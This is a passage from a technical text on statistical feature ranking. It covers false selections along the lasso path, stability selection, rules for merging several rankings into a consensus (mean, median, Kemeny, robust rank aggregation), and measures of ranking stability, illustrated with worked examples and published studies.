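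In the running example, the regression of $X_2$ on $X_1$ and $X_3$ has coefficients of 0.9 and 0, which sum to 0.9. For $X_4$, the sum is 0, so the condition holds, but only narrowly. With 120 rows and a penalty of 0.1, $X_2$ still gets a nonzero coefficient about 40 percent of the time. It takes about 5,000 rows to bring this below 5 percent.

Suppose that $X_2$ still has no effect of its own but now has a correlation of 0.6 with both $X_1$ and $X_3$. The sum is then 1.2, which breaks the condition. At a penalty of 0.1, the unfitted parts of the effects of $X_1$ and $X_3$ each contribute 0.06 to the covariance between $X_2$ and the residual. The total of 0.12 exceeds the penalty, so $X_2$ enters the model however large the sample. The coefficients of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are then 0.86, 0.07 and 0.66.

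In this version, ranking by order of entry and ranking by coefficient size can give different results. The useless $X_2$ enters first, at a penalty of 1.08, followed by $X_1$ at 0.88 and $X_3$ at 0.56. By coefficient size, $X_2$ ranks first at penalties above 0.47 but third at penalties below 0.37. $X_2$ also has the highest mutual information with the target. A consensus of mutual information and lasso entry order would therefore put it first, and the agreement between the two methods would look like confirmation that it is useful.

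### False selections without correlated features

L1-regularised regression can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones even when the features are independent. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated 1,010 rows with 1,000 independent Gaussian features. The first 200 features had a coefficient of 4, the rest had no effect, and the noise had a variance of 1. Ordinary least squares ranked all 200 relevant features above the rest, but the lasso did not.

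Lasso's order of entry did much worse. Across 100 simulations, an average of only 32 relevant features entered before the first irrelevant one, and between 22 and 54 irrelevant features entered before the last relevant one.

A rough calculation shows why. At the start of the path, the model contains no features, so all 200 effects add to the variance of the residual, which is about 3,200. A feature's covariance with the residual averages 4 if it is relevant and 0 if it is not, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 in both cases for a sample of this size. The largest of the 800 irrelevant covariances will be around 5.8, which is more than most of the relevant ones. As the penalty falls, the model explains more of the target, but shrinkage keeps part of every effect in the residual, where it acts as extra noise. Least squares avoids this problem because it does not shrink its coefficients.

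Su and colleagues also prove that, for any given share of the relevant features that lasso has found, the share of its selected features that are irrelevant has a lower bound. They assume independent Gaussian features and a dataset that grows while the ratio of rows to features and the share of features with real effects stay fixed. The bound holds along the whole path, except at penalties close to zero, and neither stronger effects nor the absence of noise can lower it.

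The assumption about the share of relevant features matters because lasso can still recover them perfectly if they are sufficiently rare and their effects are strong enough. A dataset with five important genes among thousands may be closer to that case than to the simulation with 200 relevant features out of 1,000.

The order can also change when features are nearly tied. *S-LIME* (2021) reports a simulation with 1,000 rows, independent features and no noise, in which the second and third features swapped places in about 20 percent of runs.

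Ranking by coefficient size can avoid many of these errors. Weinstein, Su and colleagues (2020), in *A Power Analysis for Model-X Knockoffs with ℓp-Regularized Statistics*, compared this with ranking by order of entry on data with 100 rows and 200 features, 20 of them relevant. When at most 10 percent of the selected features were allowed to be irrelevant, order of entry found at most 45 percent of the relevant ones, while coefficient size at a well-chosen penalty found 95 percent. Irrelevant features entered early, but their coefficients stayed small.

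Hidmi and Weinstein (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Variable Selection with Lasso Statistics in the AMP Framework*, rank features by the estimated probability that a feature is irrelevant, given its coefficient. Unlike a ranking by absolute size, this can use the coefficient's sign, for instance when nearly all real effects are positive. In their large simulated example, it found more relevant features than ranking by coefficient size did at the same share of false selections. All these comparisons used independent features, so they provide little evidence about cases like the two blood measurements, whose coefficients grew large because the measurements were correlated.

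### Choosing the penalty

Most analysts choose the penalty by cross-validation. They divide the data into five or ten parts, fit the model on all but one of them, measure its error on the remaining part, and repeat until each part has been held out once. They usually choose the penalty with the lowest average error. *Autotune* (2025) notes that the result depends on how the rows happen to be divided.

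Choosing the L1 penalty by cross-validation favours good predictions and tends to let in too many features. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009) tested this approach on 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, so the other 4,082 could have no real relation to the target. The cross-validated model still included 14 of the shuffled genes. The GFM1 study gave a feature one vote for any nonzero coefficient, a rule that would give each of those 14 genes a vote.

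Some analysts instead use the one-standard-error rule, which takes the largest penalty whose error is within one standard error of the minimum. Another option is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a term that grows with the number of selected features to a measure of training error. BIC becomes unreliable when there are no more rows than features, because the model can then fit the training data almost perfectly. In simulations in *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026) with 80 features, five of them relevant, BIC selected between 50 and 61.

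Hidmi and Weinstein prove that, under their assumptions, the penalty with the lowest estimation error also gives the best ranking by their method, so a stricter penalty is not necessarily better for ranking. Earlier work found the same for ranking by coefficient size. Cross-validation approximates this penalty, so it seems a good way to choose the penalty for ranking by coefficient size, but a poor way to choose it for deciding which features are relevant.

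The set of selected features may also be unstable at such penalties. In simulations from *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2025), the set varied more at intermediate penalties, the range that BIC and cross-validation typically choose.

### Stability selection

Stability selection makes the choice of penalty less critical by looking for features that lasso selects again and again. Meinshausen and Bühlmann describe the following procedure:

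1. Draw a random half of the rows, without replacement.
2. Run lasso on this half over a range of penalties, for example until $q$ features have entered, and record which ones they are.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Compute each feature's selection frequency.
5. Keep the features whose frequency is at least a threshold $t$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

The main attraction is a limit on the expected number of false selections, $V$. If lasso selects $q$ of the $p$ features on average and $t$ is above 0.5, then

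$$\mathbb E(V)\le\frac{q^2}{(2t-1)\,p}.$$

With $q=10$, $p=100$ and $t=0.75$, the bound is $100/(0.5\times100)=2$.

If lasso selects 10 of 100 features and does no worse than random guessing, it selects any given irrelevant feature with probability at most 0.1. Two halves of the data that share no rows are independent samples, so the probability that lasso selects the feature in both is at most 0.01. For the feature to have a selection frequency of 0.75 across such pairs of halves, lasso must select it in both halves of at least 50 percent of the pairs. This share averages at most 0.01, so the probability that it reaches 0.5 is at most $0.01/0.5=0.02$. With at most 100 irrelevant features, the bound is therefore two expected false selections.

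The bound limits the average number of false selections, so a particular dataset can produce more than two. Even two would be a lot if only five features passed the threshold. Raising $t$ to 0.9 and lowering $q$ to 8 reduces the bound to 0.8, but may exclude weaker relevant features.

The argument requires lasso to be no worse than random guessing, which is rarely in doubt. It also requires the irrelevant features to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change their joint chances of selection. Real features seldom meet this condition exactly, and a proxy clearly violates it. In random samples of 240 rows from the running example, lasso with a penalty of 0.1 selects $X_2$ about 36 percent of the time and $X_4$ about 12 percent. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that the bound nevertheless held up well in their tests on real data.

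In the bacterial dataset, only three of the six unshuffled genes stood out from the shuffled ones on the ordinary lasso path. With stability selection, the first four genes selected were all unshuffled.

A selection frequency is not the probability that a feature is relevant. It may also be a poor estimate of how often lasso would select the feature in new samples, since a simulation in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) showed a clear bias. Relevant features can also have low frequencies. *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection* (2025) notes that frequencies may fall below 0.5 in difficult problems, where the original bound no longer applies. Correlated features can split the selections between them, which newer variants such as the one in *A Stable Lasso* (2025) are designed to prevent.

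Selection frequency seems more useful for deciding where to cut a ranking than for producing one. Wang and colleagues compared penalised regression methods in 2,394 simulated settings, all with a linear target. When the features were independent, stability selection never ranked them notably better than the order in which they entered the lasso model, and sometimes ranked them worse. However, it was the method they recommended for keeping the number of false selections low.

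## Combining several scores into one ranking

Mutual information, the tree formula and lasso rank the features of the running example in three different orders, even with unlimited data. To get a single list, an analyst has to decide whether to merge scores or ranks, how to treat ties and incomplete lists, which merging rule to use, and how much weight to give each method.

### Scores or ranks

Averaging raw scores makes no sense when one is in nats and another is a regression coefficient, so analysts who merge scores rescale them first, usually so that each method's scores add up to one or run from 0 to 1. In the running example, making each method's scores add up to one gives averages of 0.45 for $X_1$, 0.37 for $X_3$, 0.18 for $X_2$ and 0 for $X_4$.

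When scores are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, one extreme score can compress all the others. In the Boston Housing regression, one feature had a permutation score of about 220. If the others scored between 0 and 5, they would all fall below 0.023 after rescaling, and permutation importance would have almost no influence on their order in the merged list. Prati (2012), in *Combining feature ranking algorithms through rank aggregation*, notes that even on a common scale, a score of 0.6 can mean different things for two methods.

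Ranks avoid both problems, and most consensus rankings use them. However, ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores. A drop from 0.238 to 0.183 nats between consecutive features counts as one place, and so does a drop from 0.004 to 0.003. If most of 1,000 features are noise, two features whose scores differ only by chance can be hundreds of places apart.

### Ties and cut-off lists

Tied features usually share the average of their positions. Lasso gives both $X_2$ and $X_4$ a coefficient of zero at a penalty of 0.1, so each gets rank 3.5. The merged ranking of the running example is then:

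| Feature | Mutual information | Tree formula | Lasso | Mean rank | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| $X_3$ | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| $X_2$ | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.83 | 3 |
| $X_4$ | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.83 | 4 |

The treatment of ties hardly matters with only four features, but it can decide the result when lasso keeps ten of 1,000, because it determines how heavily the combined ranking penalises a feature that lasso drops. Suppose two other methods rank such a feature first. Its mean rank is 4.3 if every dropped feature gets rank 11, 169 if they share their average position, and 334 if they all get rank 1,000.

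Lists that include only the top entries raise the same problem. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001), in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, faced it when merging results from search engines, which return only the first few hundred pages. They note that every way of assigning scores to unranked items produces bad results in some cases. One alternative is to compare features only in pairs. When a pair is unordered in one of the lists, Bouaguel, Ben Brahim and Limam (2013), in *Feature Selection by Rank Aggregation and Genetic Algorithms*, let the analyst choose how much disagreement to count, from none to a full disagreement.

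If most of the candidate features are probably noise, it seems best to cut every list at the same depth, k, and give all the features below the cut rank k + 1. The random order of the noise features then cannot affect the top of the merged list, and a feature that falls below the cut gets the same penalty whichever method ranked it there.

### Means, medians and votes

The mean rank favours features that rank well in every list, and one very bad rank can push a feature far down the combined ranking. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives a feature one point for every feature below it in each list. When every list ranks every feature, it produces the same order as the mean rank. *An explainable AI-driven hybrid feature selection approach for coronary artery disease diagnosis* uses the plain mean rank to merge SHAP rankings from XGBoost, a random forest and a support vector machine. Gagné, Shajari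 and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring an Intermediate Colorectal Cancer Screening Test Based on Stool Proteomics*, used the Borda count twice, first to merge 50 runs of each of five methods and then to merge the five results into a list of 25 proteins.

A feature gets a good median rank if it ranks well in at least half the lists, however badly it ranks in the others. The geometric mean depends on ratios between ranks, so falling from rank 1 to rank 2 in one list raises it by the same factor as falling from 50 to 100. It therefore favours features that come very near the top of at least one list. Voting counts the lists in which a feature is among the top $k$, regardless of its exact position.

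The choice of rule matters for the nanoparticle study, where Mehradfar and colleagues used the median. Other rules give their seven leading features these scores:

| Feature | Ranks (logistic regression, forest, XGBoost) | Median | Mean | Geometric mean | Top-ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSA EState5 | 17, 5, 4 | 5 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 2 |
| Share of ionizable lipid | 59, 4, 5 | 5 | 22.7 | 10.6 | 2 |
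| VSA EState7 | 6, 20, 1 | 6 | 9.0 | 4.9 | 2 |
| Share of PEGylated lipid | 36, 6, 3 | 6 | 15.0 | 8.7 | 2 |
| Share of sterol | 1, 7, 9 | 7 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3 |
| Lowest electronic-state index | 148, 1, 7 | 7 | 52.0 | 10.1 | 2 |
| BertzCT | 735, 9, 6 | 9 | 250.0 | 34.1 | 2 |

Sterol share is fifth by the median but ahead of the other six features by every other rule. It is the only one of the seven that all three models rank in the top ten. Someone planning experiments from this list would start with a different particle property depending on which average the analyst chose.

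The rules can also produce different rankings when the individual ranks are less extreme. In *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings*, a measure of cell texture ranked 4th, 12th and 6th in three tree models, and a measure of variation in cell area ranked 5th, 8th and 9th. Their mean ranks are equal, but texture has the better median (6 against 8) and geometric mean (6.6 against 7.1).

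Votes are easy to explain, but unanimous votes can occur by chance, especially with few candidates. In the GFM1 study, lasso kept six of the eleven genes, and the forest and XGBoost each gave a vote to their top three. If all three methods had chosen their genes at random, the probability that at least one gene would get all three votes would be 40 percent. If the two tree methods had picked the same random three, it would be 94 percent. GFM1 was the only gene to get three votes, but this is therefore weak evidence that it matters.

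### Majorities and random walks

Kemeny's rule picks the order that disagrees least with the input lists. For each candidate order, the analyst counts the pairs of features that each list ranks in the opposite order, then adds up the counts. In the running example, the order $X_1, X_3, X_2, X_4$ has two disagreements, because mutual information puts $X_2$ above $X_3$ and the tree formula puts $X_3$ above $X_1$. Every other order has at least three.

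Kemeny's rule favours features that win head-to-head comparisons. Suppose two lists rank A first and B second, while a third ranks B first and A tenth. A beats every other feature in at least two of the three lists, so Kemeny's rule puts it first. Averaging the ranks puts B first instead, with a mean of 1.67 against 4 for A. Majorities can also form a cycle, with most lists putting A above B, B above C and C above A. Kemeny's rule then chooses the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise comparisons across the lists.

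Finding that order can be slow. Twenty features have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible orders, and Dwork and colleagues proved that finding the best one is NP-hard even with four lists, so no known fast method always solves the problem. They suggest starting from any merged list and swapping adjacent features whenever a majority of the input lists ranks them the other way round. Ali and Meila compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms in *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*. They found that practical problems fall into three groups, with strong, weak or no consensus among the lists, and recommend different algorithms for each.

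Majority rules protect the combined ranking from one badly biased method. Dwork and colleagues wanted this protection against spam pages that a single search engine ranked too high. They add that no merging rule helps if spam succeeds in most of the engines. Similarly, a majority vote among forest MDI, forest SHAP and mutual information estimated from raw counts would not remove their shared bias towards features with many categories.

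Markov-chain aggregation replaces counting with a random walk from feature to feature. In one version, each step picks a list at random and then a feature at random from that list. The walk moves to that feature if the list ranks it above the current one, and otherwise stays put. A feature's score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run.

In the running example, the walk spends 68 percent of its time at $X_1$, 26 percent at $X_3$, 5 percent at $X_2$ and none at $X_4$. $X_3$ gets a much larger share than $X_2$ because the tree formula ranks $X_3$ above $X_1$, where the walk spends most of its time. A feature therefore gains more from ranking above a strong feature than above a weak one. Another version of the walk moves to a new feature only if a majority of the lists rank it above the current one, which brings the method closer to Kemeny's rule.

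### Robust rank aggregation

Robust rank aggregation rewards ranks that would be surprisingly good if the lists were random. Suppose three methods rank a feature 2nd, 3rd and 40th among 100. The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the ranks by the number of features, which gives 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40. In a random list, each value is roughly the probability of a rank at least that good.
2. Compute the probability that three independent random lists would do as well, looking at the best rank, the best two and all three:

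$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{at least one}\le 0.02)&=1-0.98^3=0.059\\
P(\text{at least two}\le 0.03)&=3(0.03)^2(0.97)+0.03^3=0.0026\\
P(\text{all three}\le 0.40)&=0.40^3=0.064
\end{aligned}
$$

3. Take the smallest probability, 0.0026, and multiply it by the number of lists to allow for having chosen the smallest. The result is 0.008.

The third rank does not affect this score. If it were 100 instead of 40, the smallest probability would still be 0.0026. Unlike the median, the method determines how many of the best ranks to count separately for each feature.

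The result looks like a p-value, and much software reports it as one. Even with random lists, it would need a correction for the number of features, since an average of up to 0.8 in 100 features would score 0.008 or less. The larger problem is the assumption that the lists are independent. If two of the three methods always produce the same list, the probability that at least two ranks are 3 or better is 0.03, more than eleven times the value calculated under independence.

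Because the methods use the same data, a noise feature that happens to correlate with the target in the sample will tend to be ranked too high by mutual information, trees and lasso alike. Even if every feature is noise, when features are standardised, the one with the strongest sample correlation ranks first by correlation, by F-statistic (a test of a single feature's linear relation to the target) and by order of entry into lasso. Among 100 features, robust rank aggregation of these three rankings gives that feature a score of $3\times0.01^3$, or three in a million.

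A small value therefore shows that the lists agree more than unrelated lists would, not that the feature is related to the target. Kolde's *RobustRankAggreg*, the standard R package, provides an exact calculation to replace the multiplication in step 3, but it also assumes independence. A valid test has to repeatedly shuffle the target, recompute every method's ranking and merge the rankings.

The assumption is more reasonable when the lists come from separate datasets. *Rank Aggregation Methods and Tools in Genomic Data Analysis* describes a predecessor of robust rank aggregation that Stuart and colleagues developed to find pairs of genes that are active together in humans, worms, flies and yeast. A chance correlation in the human data would recur in the yeast data only by coincidence. *MetaOmixTools*, a web service for merging gene lists from different studies, uses robust rank aggregation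 in a similar setting.

By contrast, *Interpretable multimodal machine learning (IMML) framework reveals pathological signatures* applies it to 100 resamples, each containing 80 percent of the same group of patients. Any two resamples share about 80 percent of their patients, so a chance pattern in one will probably appear in most of the others. The scores can still rank features, but the study's 5 percent false discovery rate does not have its usual meaning.

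### Methods that count twice

The merged order also depends on which methods are included. In the running example, the features are all Gaussian, so mutual information, correlation and the F-statistic depend only on $r^2$ and produce identical rankings. Replacing the tree formula with correlation and the F-statistic, two other common scores, gives $X_2$ a mean rank of 2.375 and $X_3$ a mean rank of 2.75, so the proxy $X_2$ moves ahead of $X_3$, which directly affects the target.

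| Methods merged | Merged order | Mean ranks in that order |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, tree formula, lasso | $X_1, X_3, X_2, X_4$ | 1.33, 2.00, 2.83, 3.83 |
| Mutual information, correlation, F-statistic, lasso | $X_1, X_2, X_3, X_4$ | 1.00, 2.375, 2.75, 3.875 |
| Tree formula, conditional mutual information, drop-and-refit | $X_3, X_1, X_2, X_4$ | 1.00, 2.00, 3.33, 3.67 |

The scores in the table are exact, so none of the differences comes from sampling error. Switching to the median, top-two votes or Kemeny's rule would not prevent the swap in the second row. The third row counts conditional association twice, because conditional mutual information and drop-and-refit importance also give the same order whenever the variables are Gaussian.

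Published rankings often combine closely related methods. Li and colleagues describe their seven methods for the dialysis data as "fundamentally different", but the F-test and mutual information both score one feature at a time, and random forest and XGBoost importance both come from trees. Three of the five methods in the colorectal cancer study use random forests: an ordinary forest, a regularised one, and Boruta, which compares each feature's forest importance with that of shuffled features. Khreich and Ayoub combined two penalised linear models, two tree ensembles and permutation importance, but kept a feature only if at least three of the five methods selected it, so neither pair of related methods could select a feature alone.

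Correlations between the rankings give a rough idea of the overlap. In the breast cancer study, they were 0.86 between XGBoost and LightGBM (both gradient boosting), 0.82 between XGBoost and the forest, and 0.67 between LightGBM and the forest. If $M$ methods have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces the random error only as much as averaging

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

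independent methods would. With the average correlation of 0.78, the three models would count as about 1.2 methods. This is probably too pessimistic, because good methods also agree when they are right. To separate shared error from shared truth, an analyst can shuffle the target and rank the features again. Any agreement that remains comes from the methods reacting to noise in the same way.

Counting rankings can be especially misleading when the rankings share measurements. In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) selected features that predict how readable people find code. Some of their 228 candidate features came from language models, which measured how predictable each part of the code is. Others came from embedding models, which turn pieces of code into vectors so that similar pieces lie close together. Pairing each of three language models with each of five embedding models gave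 15 combinations, each with its own ranking.

The 15 rankings amount to far fewer than 15 independent rankings. All of them use the same L1-regularised logistic regression and the same 1,100 code samples. The 82 traditional features, such as line length, have identical values in every combination. Each of the 99 embedding features has only five versions, and each of the 47 language-model features has only three.

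The merging rule sorts features by the number of combinations in which they are active, then by their mean selection frequency, with further criteria for ties. A feature is active if lasso selects it in at least one of 200 subsamples or in the full data. This criterion is so easy to meet that 133 of the 228 features were active in all 15 combinations, so mean selection frequency mostly determines the order of the top 133. But a feature that lasso always selected in 14 combinations and never in the fifteenth could rank no higher than 134th, below features that lasso hardly ever selected.

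### Setting weights

One remedy for double counting is to give each family of methods a single vote and divide it among the members. In the second row of the table, mutual information, correlation and the F-statistic each get a third of a vote, and lasso gets a full one. $X_3$ then has a weighted mean rank of 2.5 and $X_2$ has 2.75, which puts $X_3$ back ahead. The analyst still has to decide what counts as a family, but the weighting at least makes that decision explicit.

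Bouaguel and colleagues instead object to equal weights because some rankings lead to better predictions than others. They weight each list by the accuracy of classifiers that use it. When the models perform about equally well, such weights have little effect. In the nanoparticle study, weights proportional to the test AUCs would be 0.325 for logistic regression, 0.336 for the forest and 0.339 for XGBoost. Weighting by accuracy also favours lists that suit the classifier used to measure it, and accuracy is weak evidence of which features have unique information.

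Features already known to matter would be a better guide, but they are scarce. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) merges gene rankings from three ways of explaining a neural network, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.5. The merged ranking was evaluated by where it placed four well-known disease genes. Two ranked higher than under the best single method, one of them rising from the 91.8th percentile to the 98.7th, and the other two ranked slightly lower. Further tuning improved the positions again. With only four genes, the tuning may have fitted their peculiarities, and they cannot also serve as an independent test.

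### What a merged ranking measures

The statistical justification for Kemeny's rule makes explicit the assumption behind consensus rankings, that there is one correct order and each list is a noisy copy of it. If every pair has the same chance, below one half, of being reversed in a list, Kemeny's order is the one most likely to have produced the lists. The assumption is a reasonable simplification for search engines that try to satisfy the same user.

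The case for averaging ranks is doubtful for mutual information, tree importance and lasso. In the running example there is no noise for averaging to remove. Mutual information correctly ranks $X_2$ above $X_3$, because $X_2$ predicts the target better on its own. Lasso correctly ranks $X_3$ above $X_2$, because $X_2$ adds nothing once $X_1$ is in the model. The two methods measure different things, and the average of their ranks need not measure either.

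A feature's mean rank is the average position it would have if someone picked one of the three methods at random and used only that list. It is hard to think of a decision that depends on this number.

In the colorectal cancer study, the choice between marginal and conditional association still mattered after the scores were merged. All the patients had tested positive for blood in the stool, and Gagné and colleagues wanted proteins that would identify the false positives. Five closely related haemoglobin measurements made the consensus list of 25. The team then removed four of them as redundant because they wanted a compact set for their models. Lasso, one of the five methods, penalises redundancy, but the merged list did not show which proteins it had penalised.

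Disagreement between the lists can be more informative than their average, because a feature can get a middling mean rank for several different reasons. A feature with high mutual information and a lasso coefficient of zero is either redundant, like $X_2$, or related to the target in a way that a straight line misses. Refitting a flexible model without the feature helps distinguish the two, because the error should rise only if the feature adds information that the others lack. A feature with low mutual information and high tree importance may matter through an interaction, as each coin does in the two-coin example, or it may be a noise feature with many possible splits.

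In *Brain Age Prediction With Morphological Features Using Deep Neural Networks*, Lombardi, Monaco and colleagues (2021) used robust rank aggregation to merge 100 rankings from each of four algorithms into one list per algorithm. For a similar reason, they compared the four lists instead of merging them. The top ten features of lasso and the neural network overlapped by about 70 percent. The overlap fell as the lists grew longer, which they took as a sign that the algorithms find different features related to age.

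The best argument for merging the scores is that a feature near the top of every list matters whichever question the analyst is asking. $X_1$ ranks first or second by mutual information, the tree formula and lasso, so an analyst who cannot settle on a question can still choose it safely. This argument supports the top of a consensus ranking much better than the middle.

To find features that do well on every list, the analyst should sort them by their worst rank, not their mean or median. Li and colleagues say that their method retains a variable only if it is consistently important across methods, but an average cannot guarantee this. Patient weight came second in their consensus despite ranking thirteenth by lasso. Sorting by worst rank would have enforced their stated aim, but a low rank from any one method, even a poor one, would then be enough to place a feature low in the consensus.

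Agreement is also weaker evidence when the methods are similar. If a feature ranks first in three tree models, it has been tested three times in nearly the same way. Requiring agreement can also discard a feature that is essential for one purpose. In the two-coin example, any rule that requires a high rank from mutual information would discard both coins.

Merging is easiest to justify when the rankings are all meant to measure the same thing and differ only in details that should not matter, such as the random seed or the resample. Wang and Barr's readability study comes close to this. It used the same selection method throughout and changed only the models used to measure the features, so the consensus favours features that lasso keeps selecting when the language model or embedding model changes. They kept the top 11 features, of which four were traditional measurements, two came from embedding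 models and five from language models.

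## Testing whether a consensus ranking is reliable

A consensus ranking does not show how much it would change if the analyst repeated the work. To measure this, the analyst changes one part of the analysis at a time, reruns every method, merges the results again and compares the new ranking with the old one.

| What varies | How to vary it alone |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Keep the rows and settings, and change the seeds for forests, shuffles and tie-breaking noise |
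| Data sample | Keep the settings, and draw random subsets of the rows |
| Settings | Keep the rows and seeds, and change the lasso penalty, tree depth, number of neighbours or cut-off |
| Panel of methods | Keep everything else, and leave out one method or family of methods at a time |

It makes sense to test the effect of the seed first, because the analyst can make it as small as they like by using more trees and more shuffles. Fixing the seed does not isolate the effect of the sample, since the same random numbers act differently on different rows. If seed noise is still large, it will look like sampling error.

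### Comparing two rankings

Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. With $p$ features, no ties and a difference of $d_j$ between the two ranks of feature $X_j$, it equals

$$1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{p(p^2-1)} .$$

Kendall correlation compares the order of each pair of features in two lists. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both lists minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs.

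In the running example, mutual information gives the order $X_1, X_2, X_3, X_4$ and the tree formula gives $X_3, X_1, X_2, X_4$. The ranks differ by 1, 1, 2 and 0, so the Spearman correlation is $1-36/60=0.4$. Four of the six feature pairs are in the same order in both lists and two are reversed, so the Kendall correlation is $(4-2)/6=0.33$.

Both measures can mislead when most features are noise. If two rankings of 1,000 features have the same top ten in the same order but the other 990 are in random order, their Spearman correlation will be about 0.03. An analyst who cares about the top of the list should compare the top $k$ features instead.

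The simplest such measure is the share of the top $k$ that two lists have in common. Its weakness is that random lists overlap too, by $k^2/p$ features on average. Kuncheva's index subtracts this. If the lists share $r$ features, the index is

$$\frac{r-k^2/p}{k-k^2/p} .$$

Suppose two top-five lists drawn from 20 features share three features, an overlap of 0.6. Random lists would share 1.25 on average, so the chance-corrected index is $(3-1.25)/(5-1.25)=0.47$. With only eight features, random lists would share 3.125 on average, and the same overlap would be slightly worse than chance.

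Lasso and voting often produce lists of unequal length. Polewko-Klim and Rudnicki (2020), in *Analysis of ensemble feature selection for correlated high-dimensional RNA-Seq cancer data*, use Lustgarten's measure for this case. For lists of $a$ and $b$ features, it is

$$\frac{r-ab/p}{\min(a,b)-\max(0,\,a+b-p)} .$$

*A Stability-Oriented Biomarker Selection Framework Synergistically Driven by Robust Rank Aggregation* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and calls it the extended Kuncheva index. The name is misleading, because the formula gives 0.35 for the two top-five lists, whereas the Kuncheva index gives 0.47. Even two identical lists of five from 20 features score only 0.75. The two indices nearly agree when the lists are very short compared with the number of features, but they are not comparable in datasets with few features.

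Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, proposed a measure that avoids this problem and compares any number of lists at once. If $M$ lists contain $\bar k$ features on average, and $f_j$ is the share of lists that include $X_j$, the stability is

$$1-\frac{\frac1p\sum_j \frac{M}{M-1}\,f_j(1-f_j)}{\frac{\bar k}{p}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{p}\right)} .$$

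The numerator measures how much the selection of each feature varies between lists, and the denominator is the variation expected from random selection. In the example, four features appear in only one of the two lists, so $f_j$ is 0.5 for those and 0 or 1 for the rest. The numerator is 0.1, the denominator is 0.1875, and the stability is again 0.47. Identical lists always score 1. The measure also has a confidence interval, which makes it the best default of those described here. Like the others, it counts replacing a feature with a near-copy as a complete change. Measures that allow for substitutes are meant to correct this fault.

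### Intervals for ranks

The analyst can compute a bootstrap interval for each feature's rank to see which ranks changed, which a single stability number does not show. They draw rows with replacement until the new dataset is as large as the original, rerun all the methods and the merging, and record every feature's rank. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 90 percent of a feature's ranks form its interval.

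The intervals can be wide even for strong features. Suppose the running example has 120 rows and the analyst ranks the features by mutual information, computed from their correlations with $Y$. $X_3$ ranks above $X_2$ in about 27 percent of samples, although the true score of $X_2$ is higher. Two independent samples would rank the two features in different orders 39 percent of the time. Across samples, the middle 90 percent of ranks run from 1 to 2 for $X_1$, from 2 to 3 for $X_2$ and from 1 to 3 for $X_3$, and only $X_4$ reliably keeps the same rank. Reducing the share of samples that misorder $X_2$ and $X_3$ from 27 percent to 5 percent would take about 840 rows.

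Bootstrap intervals are only a rough guide to this variation. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the Bootstrap to Quantify the Authority of an Empirical Ranking*, proved that the usual bootstrap can misjudge the distribution of a rank however large the sample, typically because of near-ties. Drawing fewer rows than the dataset contains can fix this, but the analyst has to choose how many. The bootstrap also repeats rows, and a nearest-neighbour estimate of mutual information treats a row's duplicate as a very close neighbour, which makes every feature look more informative than it is. Subsamples drawn without replacement avoid duplicates, but they show how the ranking behaves with fewer rows.

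An interval's width should not shrink towards zero just because the same data are split more times. Khreich and Ayoub give health a coefficient of 0.215 for predicting happiness, averaged over 100 random splits of the same survey, with a 95 percent interval from 0.214 to 0.217. The standard deviation across splits was 0.007. The interval therefore measures how precisely 100 splits estimate the average over all possible splits. With 10,000 splits it would be ten times narrower, even if no more parents were surveyed.

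### Leaving out one method at a time

The analyst removes each method in turn and merges the remaining rankings to find out how much the consensus depends on the choice of methods. In the running example, removing lasso or the tree formula leaves the order at $X_1, X_3, X_2, X_4$. Without mutual information, $X_1$ and $X_3$ tie for first.

Real rankings can depend far more on one method. In the nanoparticle study, the structural complexity of the ionizable lipid ranked seventh in the consensus. Its mean rank is 7.5 if we leave out logistic regression and 370.5 if we leave out the forest, a difference large enough to treat the seventh place with caution.

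Removing one method at a time is too easy a test if the panel contains several versions of the same method. Neumann, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2016), in *Compensation of feature selection biases accompanied with improved predictive performance*, merged eight scores, four of them from random forests. Removing one of the forest scores barely changed the selected features in any of six datasets, but little change was likely because three forest scores remained. Removing all four would have been more informative.

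### Why stable rankings can be wrong

A biased method can make the same mistake in every sample. In *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*, Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011) tested eight methods on gene data from breast cancer patients. Two of them, relative entropy and Bhattacharyya distance, score a gene by how much its distribution differs between patients with good and bad outcomes. Both chose more stable sets of genes than random selection did, but those sets predicted outcomes less accurately than random ones.

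The two methods kept choosing genes with low activity and a few extreme values. A gene scored high if its extreme values happened to fall mostly in one class, because the variances of the two classes then differed greatly. The choice hardly depended on which patients had relapsed, so it stayed much the same from sample to sample.

A method that ignores the target can be even more stable. Luo and colleagues merge five scores, one of which is the feature's variance. Removing a few patients from the sample barely changes the variance, so including this score probably makes the merged list more stable without adding any information about the disease.

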